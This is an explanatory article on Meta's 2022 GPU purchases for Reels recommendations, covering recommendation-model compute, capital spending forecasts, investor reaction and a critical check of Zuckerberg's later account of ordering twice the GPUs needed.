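# Meta's 2022 GPU order for Reels and its later AI computing capacity

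## Why Reels needed GPUs that Meta lacked

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had once run short of GPUs for Reels, its short-video format, and had then ordered twice as many as it needed for Reels and its feeds. By his account, nobody at Meta yet knew how the extra chips would be used, but they left the company well placed when generative AI arrived.

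A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Companies use GPUs to train AI models, which means setting the models' parameters from data, and to run the trained models, which is called inference. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and earns nearly all its money from advertising on them, so it needs people to keep using them. TikTok, an app built around short videos that an algorithm picks for each viewer, reached the United States in 2018. Meta added Reels, its own short-video feature, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta had copied TikTok to keep users on its own apps.

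### From followed accounts to strangers' videos

Both apps had long shown people mainly posts from friends and, later, from pages and creators they followed. Meta calls this connected content. Reels consists entirely of what Meta calls unconnected content, posts from people or pages the user does not follow.

With a connected feed, the user has already done most of the choosing. Zuckerberg estimated that Meta had thousands of posts it could show each person at that stage, and hundreds of millions once it added unconnected content. Meta draws the same contrast in an engineering history of its infrastructure. The old system ranked what a few hundred friends had interacted with, while the new one had to rank everything on the platform, separately for each viewer. A post by Meta's AI group gives a larger figure, tens of billions of pieces of content outside a person's network. That figure covers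 posts of every kind, while Zuckerberg was probably counting only those the system would seriously consider.

The follow list also showed what a user liked, and a feed of strangers' videos has much less of that information to use. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022), Zuckerberg said that ten years earlier AI had not been good enough to work out people's interests without that signal. Without it, a model has to infer interest from behaviour, such as what someone watched to the end or skipped, and doing that well takes a larger model and more data. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta needed more GPUs "to train the models", and the computing power needed for training depends on the size of the model and the amount of data it trains on. The number of videos available to recommend affects it only indirectly.

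### How the system picks a video

Recommendation systems narrow down the candidate videos in stages, because running the best available model on hundreds of millions of videos every time someone opens an app would take far too much computing power.

Before a user opens Reels, a model converts each video into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar videos get similar lists. When the user opens Reels, the first stage, retrieval, uses a model that needs little computation to compare the user's recent behaviour with those lists and select a shortlist of likely matches. A ranking model then predicts how the user will respond to each video on the shortlist. The system turns these predictions into a score for each video and shows the videos with the highest scores. Large systems often split ranking into two steps, with a moderately compute-intensive model trimming the shortlist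 before the most compute-intensive one ranks the remaining videos.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ranking model needs 1 billion arithmetic operations to score one video and that retrieval shortlists 500 videos. Ranking then takes 500 billion operations per request. That figure stays the same if the pool of videos grows from 100 million to 200 million, as long as the shortlist stays at 500. Total ranking computation doubles if the shortlist doubles or if people open the app twice as often, and a model ten times as large multiplies it by about ten. Without retrieval, scoring all 100 million videos for a single request would take 200,000 times as much arithmetic as scoring the 500.

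The example leaves out the computation needed for retrieval, which is large. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists typical figures for models that Meta had in production. These models are newer than the ones behind Reels in 2022 and cover advertising as well as videos, but the funnel has the same shape. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

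| Stage | Candidates | Operations per candidate | Operations per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 million | 1–10 million | 1–10 trillion |
| Early ranking | 10,000 | 10–100 million | 0.1–1 trillion |
| Late ranking | 100 | 0.2–2 billion | 0.02–0.2 trillion |

Retrieval uses the least computation per candidate but, on these figures, the most in total. A larger pool can increase that total indirectly, by giving engineers a reason to have retrieval examine more candidates. But engineers choose how many it examines, so computation need not grow a hundred-thousandfold just because the pool did.

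### What GPUs do better, and what embedding tables demand

Meta's standard ranking model in these years was the deep learning recommendation model (DLRM), which has two parts. The first is a set of embedding tables, which hold a row of learned numbers for each item in a category, such as each post ID. The second is a neural network that makes the prediction by combining the rows for a given user and post with ordinary quantities such as the user's age.

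The neural network half suits a GPU. Its layers are matrix multiplications that apply the same weights to every candidate, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can score a large batch of videos together. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in ordinary servers, has far fewer units and devotes more of its circuitry to handling varied instructions one after another. Meta puts the difference in computation at orders of magnitude. This hardly matters for a small model, and CPUs worked well enough for Meta for years, until its models outgrew them. In May 2023, the trade publication The Next Platform reported on Meta's charts of its recommendation models, whose demands at inference had overwhelmed the modest vector units built into most CPUs.

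The tables are harder to handle on GPUs. They make up about 90% of the size of the production models that Coburn and colleagues describe. The early and late ranking models are 100–300 gigabytes each, and HSTU, a newer ranking model with a different design, is 2 terabytes. NVIDIA's A100, the leading data-centre GPU before the H100 of 2022, had at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 300-gigabyte model would need at least four of them just to hold its parameters. Scoring a video means fetching a few rows from scattered places in the tables and doing little arithmetic on each, so memory speed matters as much as calculation speed. Once engineers spread the tables over several chips, the chips must exchange rows for every batch. In training, they must also send corrections back to the chip that holds each row.

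All this traffic needs a fast network, which Meta's data centres did not have. Meta could not simply install GPUs in its existing buildings, because the new clusters needed facilities with 24 to 32 times the networking capacity, plus liquid cooling. These details come from an April 2023 Reuters investigation, which drew on a September 2022 internal memo by Santosh Janardhan, Meta's new head of infrastructure, and on four people familiar with the work.

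GPUs were not an ideal fit for inference either. Joel Coburn, a Meta engineer who co-wrote the 2025 chip paper, said at the 2023 event covered by The Next Platform that GPUs "were not designed with inference in mind" and ran real models inefficiently. *MTIA v1* (2023), Meta's announcement of its in-house chip, likewise called GPUs "not always optimal" for the company's recommendation work. Meta was promoting its own chip both times, but the criticism is specific and comes from people who were running the models. The case for GPUs was strongest in training, though for inference they were the chips on the market that could handle the work.

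### Meta's position in 2021 and early 2022

By 2021 Meta could estimate how much user time it was losing to TikTok. Internal estimates that the US District Court for the District of Columbia cites put the loss at 4–7% among active Facebook users and 4–5% among active Instagram users. Those averages included many people who had never installed TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, the loss was 17–26%. Tom Alison, who became head of Facebook that year, testified that falling use was the app's biggest challenge and that the company mainly blamed TikTok.

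Reels was growing fast, but when Zuckerberg was asked on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (February 2, 2022) whether the shift to short video differed from earlier changes of format, he answered that TikTok was "so big as a competitor already" and still growing quickly.

On the same call, Meta also discussed its loss of advertising data. In 2021 Apple had begun requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them, and many refused. Meta lost data that it used to target advertisements and measure whether they worked. Dave Wehner, then chief financial officer, estimated that this would cost Meta "on the order of $10 billion" in 2022 revenue, compared with total revenue of nearly $118 billion in 2021. Meta responded partly by trying to predict better from less data, which also required larger models and more computing power. Wehner attributed part of the capital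 spending planned for 2022 to AI across the whole family of apps. Meta therefore had at least two reasons to want GPUs, Reels and advertising, but Zuckerberg did not mention advertising in his 2024 account.

How short of GPUs was Meta? Reuters reported that until 2022 the company ran its AI workloads largely on CPUs, and four of its sources said the lack of capacity was slowing Meta's response to both TikTok and Apple. That needs squaring with Meta's own history, in which the company's first AI clusters linked about 4,000 GPUs each and trained ranking and recommendation models. The likeliest reading is that CPUs dominated inference, while training already used GPUs but did not have enough of them. A typical training job in 2022 took 128 GPUs, so one cluster had room for about 31 at a time, shared among every team with a model to improve. (By August 2026 Meta's main advertising model alone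 was training on several thousand, according to Meta (2026).)

Meta had tried two alternatives to GPUs for inference. It bought NNP-I accelerators, which the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis identifies as an Intel product, but its recommendation models soon outgrew them. It also designed its own chip. Two of Reuters's sources said that by 2021 Meta's combination of CPUs and the in-house chip had proved slower and less efficient than a GPU-based system, which could also run a wider range of models. Executives cancelled a large-scale rollout of the chip planned for 2022 and, according to one source, ordered billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA GPUs that year instead. Meta declined to comment on the chip's performance or the order.

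Reuters did not name the cancelled chip. It was probably MTIA v1, an inference chip that Meta (2023) later said it had designed in 2020 and that Coburn and colleagues call "experimental". Meta kept developing its own chips. The successor that Coburn and colleagues describe now serves recommendations at scale, and Meta (2026) has presented MTIA 300, an in-house chip for training. In 2022, however, none of these chips was ready, and Meta, which had hoped to avoid buying GPUs for inference, needed them for both inference and training.

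### The 15% gain and the October admission

The best public evidence that larger recommendation models were worthwhile came from Meta's earnings call on July 27, 2022. Zuckerberg said that watch time in the Reels video player on Facebook rose by 15% after Meta launched "a new large AI model for recommendations". Content from accounts a person didn't follow then made up about 15% of their Facebook feed and slightly more of their Instagram feed, and he expected those shares to more than double by the end of 2023.

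The evidence does not show that GPUs produced the 15% gain. Zuckerberg named no hardware and did not say whether the figure came from a controlled test or from comparing watch time before and after the launch. Meta's AI group later credited a 15% rise in the same player to "various AI algorithm advancements", including a new retrieval design, and did not mention GPUs. Its undated post also places the rise "last fall", which is hard to reconcile with an announcement in July, so the two statements may not describe the same gain. The closest link to GPUs is in remarks by Alison that Quartz reported. He said the first phase of Meta's technology roadmap was to move its recommendation systems to GPUs so that they would perform better. The July model may well have been part of that move, but Meta has not said so in any of these accounts. The result is better evidence for bigger or better-designed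 models than for any particular chip.

Zuckerberg said more about how Meta had fallen behind. In October 2022 he told Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, that he had at first taken short video for "a shorter version of YouTube". *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (Mellor, 2022) quotes him as saying he "sort of missed" that people interact differently with content they discover. It had come to matter less who made a video, as long as it was the best one to show. He was talking about the product and did not mention chips, but the admission came eighteen months before he spoke to Patel and supports the part of his later account in which Meta was catching up.

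## What Meta ordered and spent in 2022 and 2023

Meta budgeted for a large increase in AI hardware before 2022 began. On its October 2021 earnings call (transcribed by MarketBeat), Meta forecast capital expenditure (capex) of about $19 billion for 2021 and $29–34 billion for 2022. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, networks and data centres, and Meta's figure includes principal payments on finance leases. The company said AI was a large factor in the increase and would improve advertising as well as ranking and recommendations, including for video. Meta (2023) reported actual capex of $32.04 billion for 2022, so whatever it paid for GPUs that year did not push the total above the forecast range.

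Meta's capital spending rose from about $5.5 billion in the first quarter of 2022 to $7.7 billion in the second and $9.5 billion in the third. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2022 Follow Up Call* (2022) on July 27, KeyBanc analyst Justin Patterson asked how far the company had got in "increasing GPU intensity". Susan Li, then vice president of finance and soon to be chief financial officer, replied that AI for ranking and recommendations in ads, Reels and feed was driving much of that year's increase in capital spending.

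Li said that Meta expected the increases to continue as it received "scheduled server deliveries" and reached construction milestones. This helps a little with dating the order, because it means that by late July Meta had already arranged at least some of the servers due in the following months. But Li did not mention GPUs in her answer or say which chips the servers contained.

### The September memo and the new data centres

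At the end of the summer, Zuckerberg spent five hours with his top executives reviewing Meta's computing capacity, with a focus on AI. Reuters learned of the meeting from a memo that Janardhan, the infrastructure chief, posted internally on September 20. In it, he described "a significant gap in our tooling, workflows and processes" for AI development and called for heavy investment. He had taken over in a reorganisation that began that spring, during which more than a dozen executives left and almost all of the AI infrastructure leadership changed.

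In the memo, Janardhan complained of a shortage of chips, but he also wanted Meta to change its software systems and the physical design of its infrastructure. GPUs draw more power than CPUs, give off more heat and have to sit close together. The existing designs were unsuitable for them, so Meta paused or cancelled data centres in four locations. Ordering GPUs on this scale therefore also committed the company to new buildings and networks.

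Li explained the replacement design on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Follow Up Call* (2023). The design packs more computing into each rack, so sites can be smaller, faster to build and less expensive. Meta would also build in phases, starting a site with less capacity and filling it quickly if the company needed more.

The new buildings could house both AI and non-AI work. Li told analysts on the main call that day, according to Meta's *Earnings Call Transcript*, that this would give Meta more options "as we better understand our demand for AI over time". In February 2023, then, the company did not yet know how much AI capacity it would need. The previous October, Wehner, her predecessor as chief financial officer, had talked about data centres equipped specifically for the next generation of AI hardware, though the two may have been describing the same design with a different emphasis.

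Meta cancelled multiple data-centre projects when it abandoned its old plans, and took a $1.34 billion charge in the last quarter of 2022. It reversed $224 million of that charge during 2023.

### October 2022 and the investor revolt

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022), held on October 26, Wehner forecast capital expenditure of $34–39 billion for 2023. He said expanding AI capacity accounted for substantially all of the growth, because AI needed more expensive servers and networking equipment, and new data centres to house them.

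This applies only to the growth in spending. Meta then expected to spend $32–33 billion in 2022, so the growth between the midpoints of the two forecasts was about $4 billion. Wehner did not say how much of the other $32.5 billion would go to AI.

Li said Meta would continue its AI investments if they produced significant gains in engagement and revenue, and if not, "we'll pace our spending accordingly". As early evidence she cited July's 15% gain in Reels watch time, which she said had grown since then. She attributed the gain to "scaling our recommendations models", linking it to larger models more firmly than Zuckerberg had. Her condition was looser than it sounds, because the 2023 programme was going ahead and Wehner had said that the returns would inform the scale of AI investment beyond that year.

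Investors heard all this as Meta reported that revenue had fallen 4% from a year earlier and net income 52% (Fortune, 2022). The shares fell nearly 20% after the October guidance, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The spending projections for 2023 were far higher than Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik and others had expected (Westenhaver, 2022).

Investors were unhappy about both AI infrastructure and the metaverse, Zuckerberg's project for shared virtual worlds. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked on the call what the AI investments would let Meta do differently and when investors would see engagement or revenue from them. Justin Post of Bank of America asked whether the company was paying for a one-time build or had become permanently more capital-intensive. Li said that would depend on the returns. In separate questions about the metaverse, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked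 how much revenue it could bring in over three to five years, and Youssef Squali of Truist asked Zuckerberg to rate its progress.

Two of Reuters's sources said that before Peter Thiel left Meta's board in early 2022, he told Zuckerberg and his executives that they were complacent about the core social media business and too focused on the metaverse, and that this left Meta vulnerable to TikTok. His complaint was almost the opposite of Nowak's, and someone who agreed with it could reasonably have wanted Meta to spend more on recommendations.

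The two projects also affect Meta's accounts differently. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and metaverse software, lost $3.7 billion in the third quarter. Its costs were rising mainly because of spending on staff and technology development, which reduces profit immediately. Servers reduce cash when Meta pays for them but reduce profit only gradually, through depreciation.

Free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capex, fell to $173 million in the quarter from $9.5 billion a year earlier, according to Meta (2022). About $5.0 billion of that drop came from higher capex and $4.4 billion from weaker operating cash flow. The loss at Reality Labs grew by only about $1.0 billion over the same period. The objection to capex was therefore serious in its own right, although the capex paid for ordinary data centres as well as AI. Nobody can say how much of the fall in the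 shares was due to either project, since the advertising business was shrinking too.

Some analysts objected, but Brian Fitzgerald of Wells Fargo told Covering Companies, a student business-news site, that "for all the pushback" Meta was investing for the future and that things would balance out beyond 2023.

### From $36.5 billion to $28.1 billion

Over the next year Meta cut its capex forecast for 2023 four times.

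| Date | Forecast for 2023 | Midpoint | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26, 2022 | $34–39 billion | $36.5 billion | Growth almost entirely from AI capacity |
| November 9, 2022 | $34–37 billion | $35.5 billion | No specific reason |
| February 1, 2023 | $30–33 billion | $31.5 billion | Less data-centre construction |
| July 26, 2023 | $27–30 billion | $28.5 billion | Savings, mainly on non-AI servers; delays |
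| October 25, 2023 | $27–29 billion | $28.0 billion | No specific reason |

Meta (2024) reported that its actual spending in 2023 was $28.10 billion, which was 23% below the October midpoint and 12% below its 2022 spending.

Meta announced the first cut two weeks after the October call in its *Form 8-K* (2022), a regulatory filing that also announced about 11,000 layoffs. In the accompanying letter to employees, Zuckerberg said he was in the middle of "a thorough review of our infrastructure spending" and believed infrastructure could remain an advantage for Meta at a lower cost.

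February's cut was the largest, lowering the midpoint of the forecast range by $4 billion. Meta attributed it to lower construction spending under the new data-centre design. Li said on the same day that the company was "still planning to grow AI capacity significantly".

In July Meta (2023) cut its capex forecast by another $3 billion. Part of the cut came from cost savings, particularly on non-AI servers. Meta had been using its CPU servers for longer because newer ones were improving more slowly, which probably meant buying fewer replacements. The rest was spending that slipped into 2024 because projects and equipment deliveries were late. Meta said it had not reduced its overall investment plans. Meta (2023) made the last and smallest cut in October, when it also forecast that capex would rise again in 2024 as construction picked up at sites using the new design.

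Meta never explained a cut by saying it would buy fewer GPUs. This is only limited evidence that it didn't reduce its GPU purchases, because the company was trying to show investors restraint without appearing to retreat from AI, and construction and old servers were convenient places to find savings. The late equipment could also have included GPUs, since Meta didn't specify.

Investors may well have hastened the cuts. But Janardhan had called for a redesign of Meta's physical infrastructure five weeks before the October call, so some of the construction savings probably would have come anyway. Meta did not abandon its AI expansion, if that is what investors wanted.

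### What Reuters found out about the order

Reuters reported the GPU purchase a year before Zuckerberg described it to Patel. The investigation drew on interviews with 12 people, but the report of a purchase worth billions of dollars came from only one of them, and neither Meta nor NVIDIA confirmed it. Reuters referred to "orders", so the 2022 order may have been several purchases.

One anonymous source is weak support for such a large claim, but the circumstances are consistent with it. Meta's capex rose by almost $13 billion between 2021 and 2022, enough to cover billions of dollars in GPU purchases. Zuckerberg also said on the February 2023 call that Meta had moved its recommendation models from CPUs to GPUs and was using larger models. Meta very likely bought a great many GPUs, but the number is much less certain.

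Neither Reuters nor Meta's forecasts and results give the number of chips, the price per chip, the signing date or the split between A100s and H100s. Without a price or an exact total, "billions" of dollars could mean very different numbers of chips. At an assumed $20,000 per GPU, $2 billion would buy 100,000 chips and $6 billion would buy 300,000.

The H100's release dates slightly narrow down which GPU model Meta ordered. NVIDIA announced the chip in March 2022. On September 20, the same date as Janardhan's memo, NVIDIA said that the H100 was in full production and that its partners would release the first systems in October. The GPUs Meta installed as its spending climbed that spring and summer were therefore almost certainly A100s or older models. An order signed in 2022 for later delivery could have been for A100s, H100s or both.

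### Why capex cannot supply the missing number

Meta's total spending is a poor guide to its GPU purchases. Reuters reported that the AI overhaul raised capex by about $4 billion a quarter, but that is roughly the increase in all of Meta's capex, which includes land, buildings, networks and ordinary servers. Li had also told analysts in October that Meta was still adding data-centre space for non-AI work.

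A company's total capex can fall while its spending on AI servers rises. In an invented example, a company spends $10 billion on AI servers and $22 billion on everything else in one year, then $14 billion on each the next. Its capex falls from $32 billion to $28 billion, but its spending on AI servers rises by 40%. Something like this may have happened at Meta, whose capex fell by a similar amount in 2023 even though Li had said AI capacity would grow significantly. Meta's quarterly capex fell from $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to $6.4 billion in the second quarter of 2023, which anyone using capex as a proxy for GPU purchases would take as a sign that Meta had lost interest in AI.

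Meta counts capex when it pays, which can be long after it signs an order. At the end of 2022, it still owed $3.3 billion for property and equipment already on its books. GPUs that Meta ordered in 2022 could therefore appear in its capex for 2022, 2023 or, if they were among the late deliveries, 2024.

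## What Zuckerberg said in 2024, checked against the record

The claim that Meta bought twice the GPUs it needed comes from Zuckerberg. He told the story twice in early 2024, eleven weeks apart, and the versions differ on how much extra capacity he wanted and what he wanted it for.

### The February and April accounts

Zuckerberg gave the first version in his prepared remarks on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), held on February 1. He told investors that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year and was well placed because of what it had learned from Reels. He said Meta had at first "under-built our GPU clusters for Reels" and that, while it was dealing with this, he decided to build enough capacity for Reels and for "another Reels-sized AI service that we expected to emerge". He called the decision "somewhat controversial" and said it had raised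 many questions about capital spending.

On April 18, Patel asked how Zuckerberg had known to buy H100s, and said he assumed the purchases began in 2022, when Meta's share price was falling. Zuckerberg replied, "I think it was because we were working on Reels." He described the shortage and recalled deciding that Meta must never be in that position again. He said the plan was to order enough GPUs for Reels, ranking content and feed, and then "double that".

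Patel had invited Zuckerberg to correct the date, but he neither corrected nor confirmed it, and his answer didn't mention the H100. The often-repeated statement that Zuckerberg ordered H100s in 2022 therefore combines Patel's assumption with Zuckerberg's story.

The two versions also imply different surpluses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Reels needed 100,000 GPUs and the other feeds needed 50,000. In the February version, Meta builds a second Reels-sized block and has 100,000 GPUs to spare. In the April version, it doubles the whole 150,000 and has 150,000 to spare. Zuckerberg also spoke of building capacity in February but of ordering chips in April, which could change the surplus again. If Meta already owned 30,000 of the 150,000 GPUs it needed, doubling an order for the missing 120,000 would give it 270,000 in total, with 120,000 to spare. Knowing exactly how many GPUs Reels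 needed would therefore not be enough to work out the surplus from what he said.

His two accounts of what the extra chips were for are easier to reconcile. In February he said Meta expected another AI service, and in April he spoke of "something on the horizon that we can't see yet". A company can expect to need capacity for a new product without knowing what the product will be. When Patel asked whether he had known it would be AI, Zuckerberg said Meta thought it would have something to do with "training large models", but that he had personally thought it would probably involve content. The April answer probably better reflects what he had in mind, since he was replying to a direct question and claimed less foresight.

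### Earlier and later versions

Zuckerberg had given investors a vaguer version nine months before the February call, without singling out Reels as the reason or giving a multiple. According to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he said on April 26, 2023 that "a couple of years ago" he had asked his infrastructure teams for ambitious plans that would cover Meta's existing products and provide "enough buffer capacity for major new products". He called this the main driver of the rise in capex and said Meta was "no longer behind" in AI infrastructure.

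"A couple of years" before April 2023 would be 2021, a year earlier than Patel's date. Both could be right if Meta planned the capacity in 2021 and bought most of the chips in 2022, which would fit the large capex increase it forecast in October 2021. But Janardhan was still describing a serious gap in September 2022, so any buffer Zuckerberg had asked for in 2021 was probably still only a plan.

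Zuckerberg told the story differently again in 2024, in a live interview with Gilbert and Rosenthal (2024), hosts of the business-history podcast *Acquired*. He recalled deciding to build "the AI infrastructure that we needed" and to expand Reality Labs, although he knew that many investors "would hate it". He said the company changed its name at around the time of these investments. The change came in October 2021, which again points to a decision that year. He spoke of doubling down only in the sense of committing more heavily, and he didn't mention spare GPUs.

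Susan Li's account is the closest thing to confirmation from another executive. In June 2025, Stripe co-founder John Collison suggested to her on his podcast that Meta had already expanded its GPU capacity for its feeds when other companies realised they needed GPUs for generative AI. Li agreed that there was some truth in this. She said Meta had not wanted "to miss the boat", so it had built enough capacity "for Reels, but also for future things" and had then found very good uses for it.

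Li was a senior finance executive throughout 2022, so she was in a position to know. But she was responding to a leading remark more than a year after Zuckerberg's accounts became public, and like him, she had an interest in presenting the spending as wise. Her answer supports the claim that Meta wanted some spare capacity, though she didn't say how much.

### The shortage and the 2022 build-up

The shortage is the best-supported part of the story. Before Janardhan's memo, Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, sent staff one in June 2022 about priorities for the second half of the year, which the Daily Star reproduces in *Read Meta's internal memo warning employees of 'serious times' ahead*. Cox wrote that he had chosen the areas with the biggest gaps between what Meta had and what its plans required. Under Reels and recommendations, he listed a push to "5x the amount of available GPUs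 in our data centers by end of year".

Fortune (2022) reported the target on July 1, five months before ChatGPT came out, so nobody can have adjusted it to fit later events. The article is also a second source for the 2022 purchases, independent of the one person who told Reuters about them. But Cox didn't say how many GPUs Meta already had, and the memo doesn't establish that Meta reached the target.

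The Reuters investigation, which The Japan Times (2023) and Cyprus Mail's *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023) carried, also supports the claim of a shortage. It described Meta as several steps behind Google, which had been deploying its own AI chips since 2015. Zuckerberg's admission that Meta had under-built matches what his executives were writing in 2022.

### Was there a doubling?

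Cox's fivefold target neither confirms nor rules out the doubling. If Meta had 10,000 GPUs available in the middle of 2022, again a made-up number, the target was 50,000. If Zuckerberg's account is right, half of those might have met known needs and half might have been spare. But Cox listed the whole push under Reels and recommendations and mentioned no reserve, so the more natural reading is that Meta wanted all 50,000 for that work. The extra chips could also have been due for delivery after December, in which case the target did not include them.

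Meta's finance executives didn't mention a reserve of GPUs either when they explained the spending to investors. On the July follow-up call, Li named only ads, Reels and feed, and Wehner named the same three in October. Nowak asked that day what the AI investments would make possible, which gave Li an obvious chance to mention a future service, but Li talked about watch time on Reels and improvements to advertising tools.

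Li did describe something like a buffer on the October call. According to Meta's transcript, she said the company had stepped up its data-centre investment in recent years to "build sort of ahead of our anticipated capacity needs". She was describing the part of capex that was *not* for AI, and the spare capacity she meant was data-centre space. Zuckerberg's "buffer capacity" of April 2023 could have included that space as well as GPUs. In 2024 he may have been remembering a general instruction to build ahead and telling it as a story about chips.

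The silence in 2022 about spare capacity is only moderate evidence against Zuckerberg's 2024 account. Investors were already angry about spending, and telling them that half of a multibillion-dollar order had no assigned use would have made them angrier. Meta also had no reason to tell TikTok's owner or Google how much computing power it planned to hold in reserve.

More fundamentally, Reels never needed a fixed number of GPUs, because Meta could always train a larger ranking model or have retrieval examine more videos. In *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* (*Stratechery*, spring 2025), he said that extra GPUs had always earned Meta more in recommendations or advertising than they would in a cloud business, and that nobody could "perfectly forecast" how many to build. He described having to choose between giving more chips to the Reels team and giving them to another. If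 so, "twice what Reels needed" means twice what some plan allotted to Reels, and a more ambitious plan would have left a smaller surplus. An outsider who hasn't seen the plan can therefore learn very little from the word "double".

Li described the same problem from the accounting side. She told Collison that Meta can say exactly which product an employee works on but does not label its GPUs by product, because it wants to be able to move computing power to wherever demand suddenly rises. An auditor with full access to Meta's data centres therefore could not identify the spare half of the 2022 order by inspecting the racks. The evidence would have to come from the capacity plans and purchase approvals of the time.

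The account of the doubling rests on Zuckerberg's word, and there are good reasons to treat it with caution. All the versions date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when having spare GPUs had begun to look like foresight. On the February call he told investors to expect Meta to keep "investing aggressively" in computing, and an earlier unpopular bet that had paid off was a convenient precedent for that. He also never gave a figure for the doubling, in chips or dollars.

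In Zuckerberg's favor, he admitted a mistake. He told Patel that the decision "came from being behind" and that most of Meta's good decisions follow from having "messed something up before". This makes him more believable in general, but other people had already documented the mistake, and his honesty about the shortage doesn't show that he remembered the remedy accurately. He also had little to lose, because the admission makes the recovery more impressive.

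The consistency of Zuckerberg's main claim is stronger evidence. In April 2023 and in both of the 2024 accounts, he said that Meta had decided to build beyond the needs it could identify, and Li later said much the same. He gave two of these three accounts to investors in prepared remarks, where a false statement about the past could expose the company to lawsuits, although a claim without numbers would be hard to disprove. Meta therefore probably planned for substantial spare capacity. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that meant twice the GPUs or a generous margin that Zuckerberg later rounded up to double.

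### How much he foresaw

Zuckerberg's phrase "training large models" does not necessarily refer to language models, though it can easily sound like a prediction of ChatGPT. In July 2022, he had also called Meta's new recommendation system a "large AI model", so someone thinking about Reels could have expected the next important product to need large models of that kind. He also told Patel he had thought it would probably be something to do with content, which is consistent with that reading.

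Meta knew about language models. Cox's memo lists them among the company's research priorities, alongside translation and an expansion of the Research SuperCluster, Meta's computing cluster for AI researchers. But he didn't present language models as a coming service on the scale of Reels. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta set up its generative AI product group after ChatGPT and the new image generators had appeared.

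Zuckerberg also told Gilbert and Rosenthal that, a few years earlier, he would have predicted that holograms seen through glasses would arrive before "full-scale AI". He said much the same to Stratechery in 2025. If he held that view in 2021 or 2022, he was not buying GPUs for chatbots.

This leaves the much smaller claim that he expected *something* to need the capacity and was willing to pay for it in advance. That still took some nerve with the share price falling, but the risk was lower than it looks because Meta could use the GPUs in its existing business if nothing new came along. In 2025 Li told Collison that if Meta's new AI products needed less computing power than planned, the core business would readily use the excess, up to some point. She was talking about later investments, but the same reasoning applies to a reserve bought in 2022, when Meta was trying to improve Reels and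 repair its advertising business.

### What investors objected to

Zuckerberg's remark that Meta "faced a lot of questions about capex spending" is accurate, as the October 2022 call shows. Near the end of that call, Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies told Meta's executives that investors felt there were too many "experimental bets versus proven bets on the core". Li told Collison that some large shareholders she spoke to afterwards had no questions. One portfolio manager said his team only wanted her to hear its feedback, which was blunt.

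The criticism that Li remembered best, though, was about the metaverse. An investor said he was glad that somebody was building "the next mobile platform", but asked why he should own the shares now instead of waiting until the product was ready. Zuckerberg also treated the metaverse separately in his answer to Thill. He was confident about Reels and recommendations, and called the metaverse a longer-term effort.

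Commentators did not single out the GPUs either. Mobile Dev Memo's *Meta Q3 2022 earnings*, written just after the results, said Meta was running several extremely expensive projects at once, which together had "obviously challenged investor patience". In 2025, Stratechery's *Facebook is Dead; Long Live Meta* linked the fall in the shares to metaverse losses and a slowing core business.

Investors objected to Meta's total spending, of which AI servers were a large and growing part. They could hardly have objected to a doubled GPU order, since Meta had not told them about one. Zuckerberg may have meant that colleagues argued with him about the reserve, which would fit the phrase "at the time the decision was somewhat controversial" well, but Li didn't mention any such argument to Collison.

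### How the story grew in the press

Some reporters attributed far more to the Reels decision than Zuckerberg had. After the February call, VentureBeat's *Inside Meta's AI strategy* repeated his forecast that by the end of 2024 Meta would have 350,000 H100s, or about 600,000 H100 equivalents counting its other GPUs. (H100 equivalents express a mixed stock of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power.) The article's explanation for all this capacity was "Surprise, surprise — Instagram Reels."

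Zuckerberg didn't say that an order from 2022 had supplied the fleet, but his wording made it easy to think he had. He gave the fleet figures and went straight on to the lesson of Reels, without saying which chips had come from which decision. The figures were a forecast for eleven months ahead, and he credited Meta's position to the lesson of having once built too little. He also told Patel in April that 350,000 was "the whole fleet" and that much of Meta's AI computing went to ranking and to serving its users.

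Computer Weekly made a different error, reporting that Meta expected to use ten times as much computing capacity *each year* and linking this to the early shortage at Reels. That growth would have taken Meta from 600,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 6 million by the end of 2025. Zuckerberg had described an industry trend in which developers trained each year's leading language models with roughly ten times the computation of the year before. He said that Meta had no clear expectation of how much future models would need, and that the infrastructure outside its training clusters "obviously isn't growing as quickly".

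## How far the order explains Llama and Meta's compute, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Meta released the first models in Llama, its family of large language models, which learn to predict text and can then write it. Very little of the company's AI hardware was being used for such models. Li said that month that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels", Reuters reported. On Meta's follow-up call she also said the capital spending was an investment in AI, mainly for the company's existing apps.

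So if half of the 2022 order was a reserve, it was not idle when generative AI took off, because either the ranking and advertising teams were already using it or NVIDIA had not yet delivered it.

### The machines that trained Llama

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) estimates that developing the models took 2,048 A100s about five months. The final training runs for the four models used 1.77 million GPU hours, about a quarter of what 2,048 chips provide in that time. Experiments and failed runs presumably took much of the rest.

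The first Llama paper doesn't name the cluster, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 1 and 2 both ran on Meta's Research SuperCluster. StorageReview's *Meta Unveils 24,576 GPU Data Center Scale Cluster to Advance AI Innovation* gives the cluster's size as 16,000 A100s.

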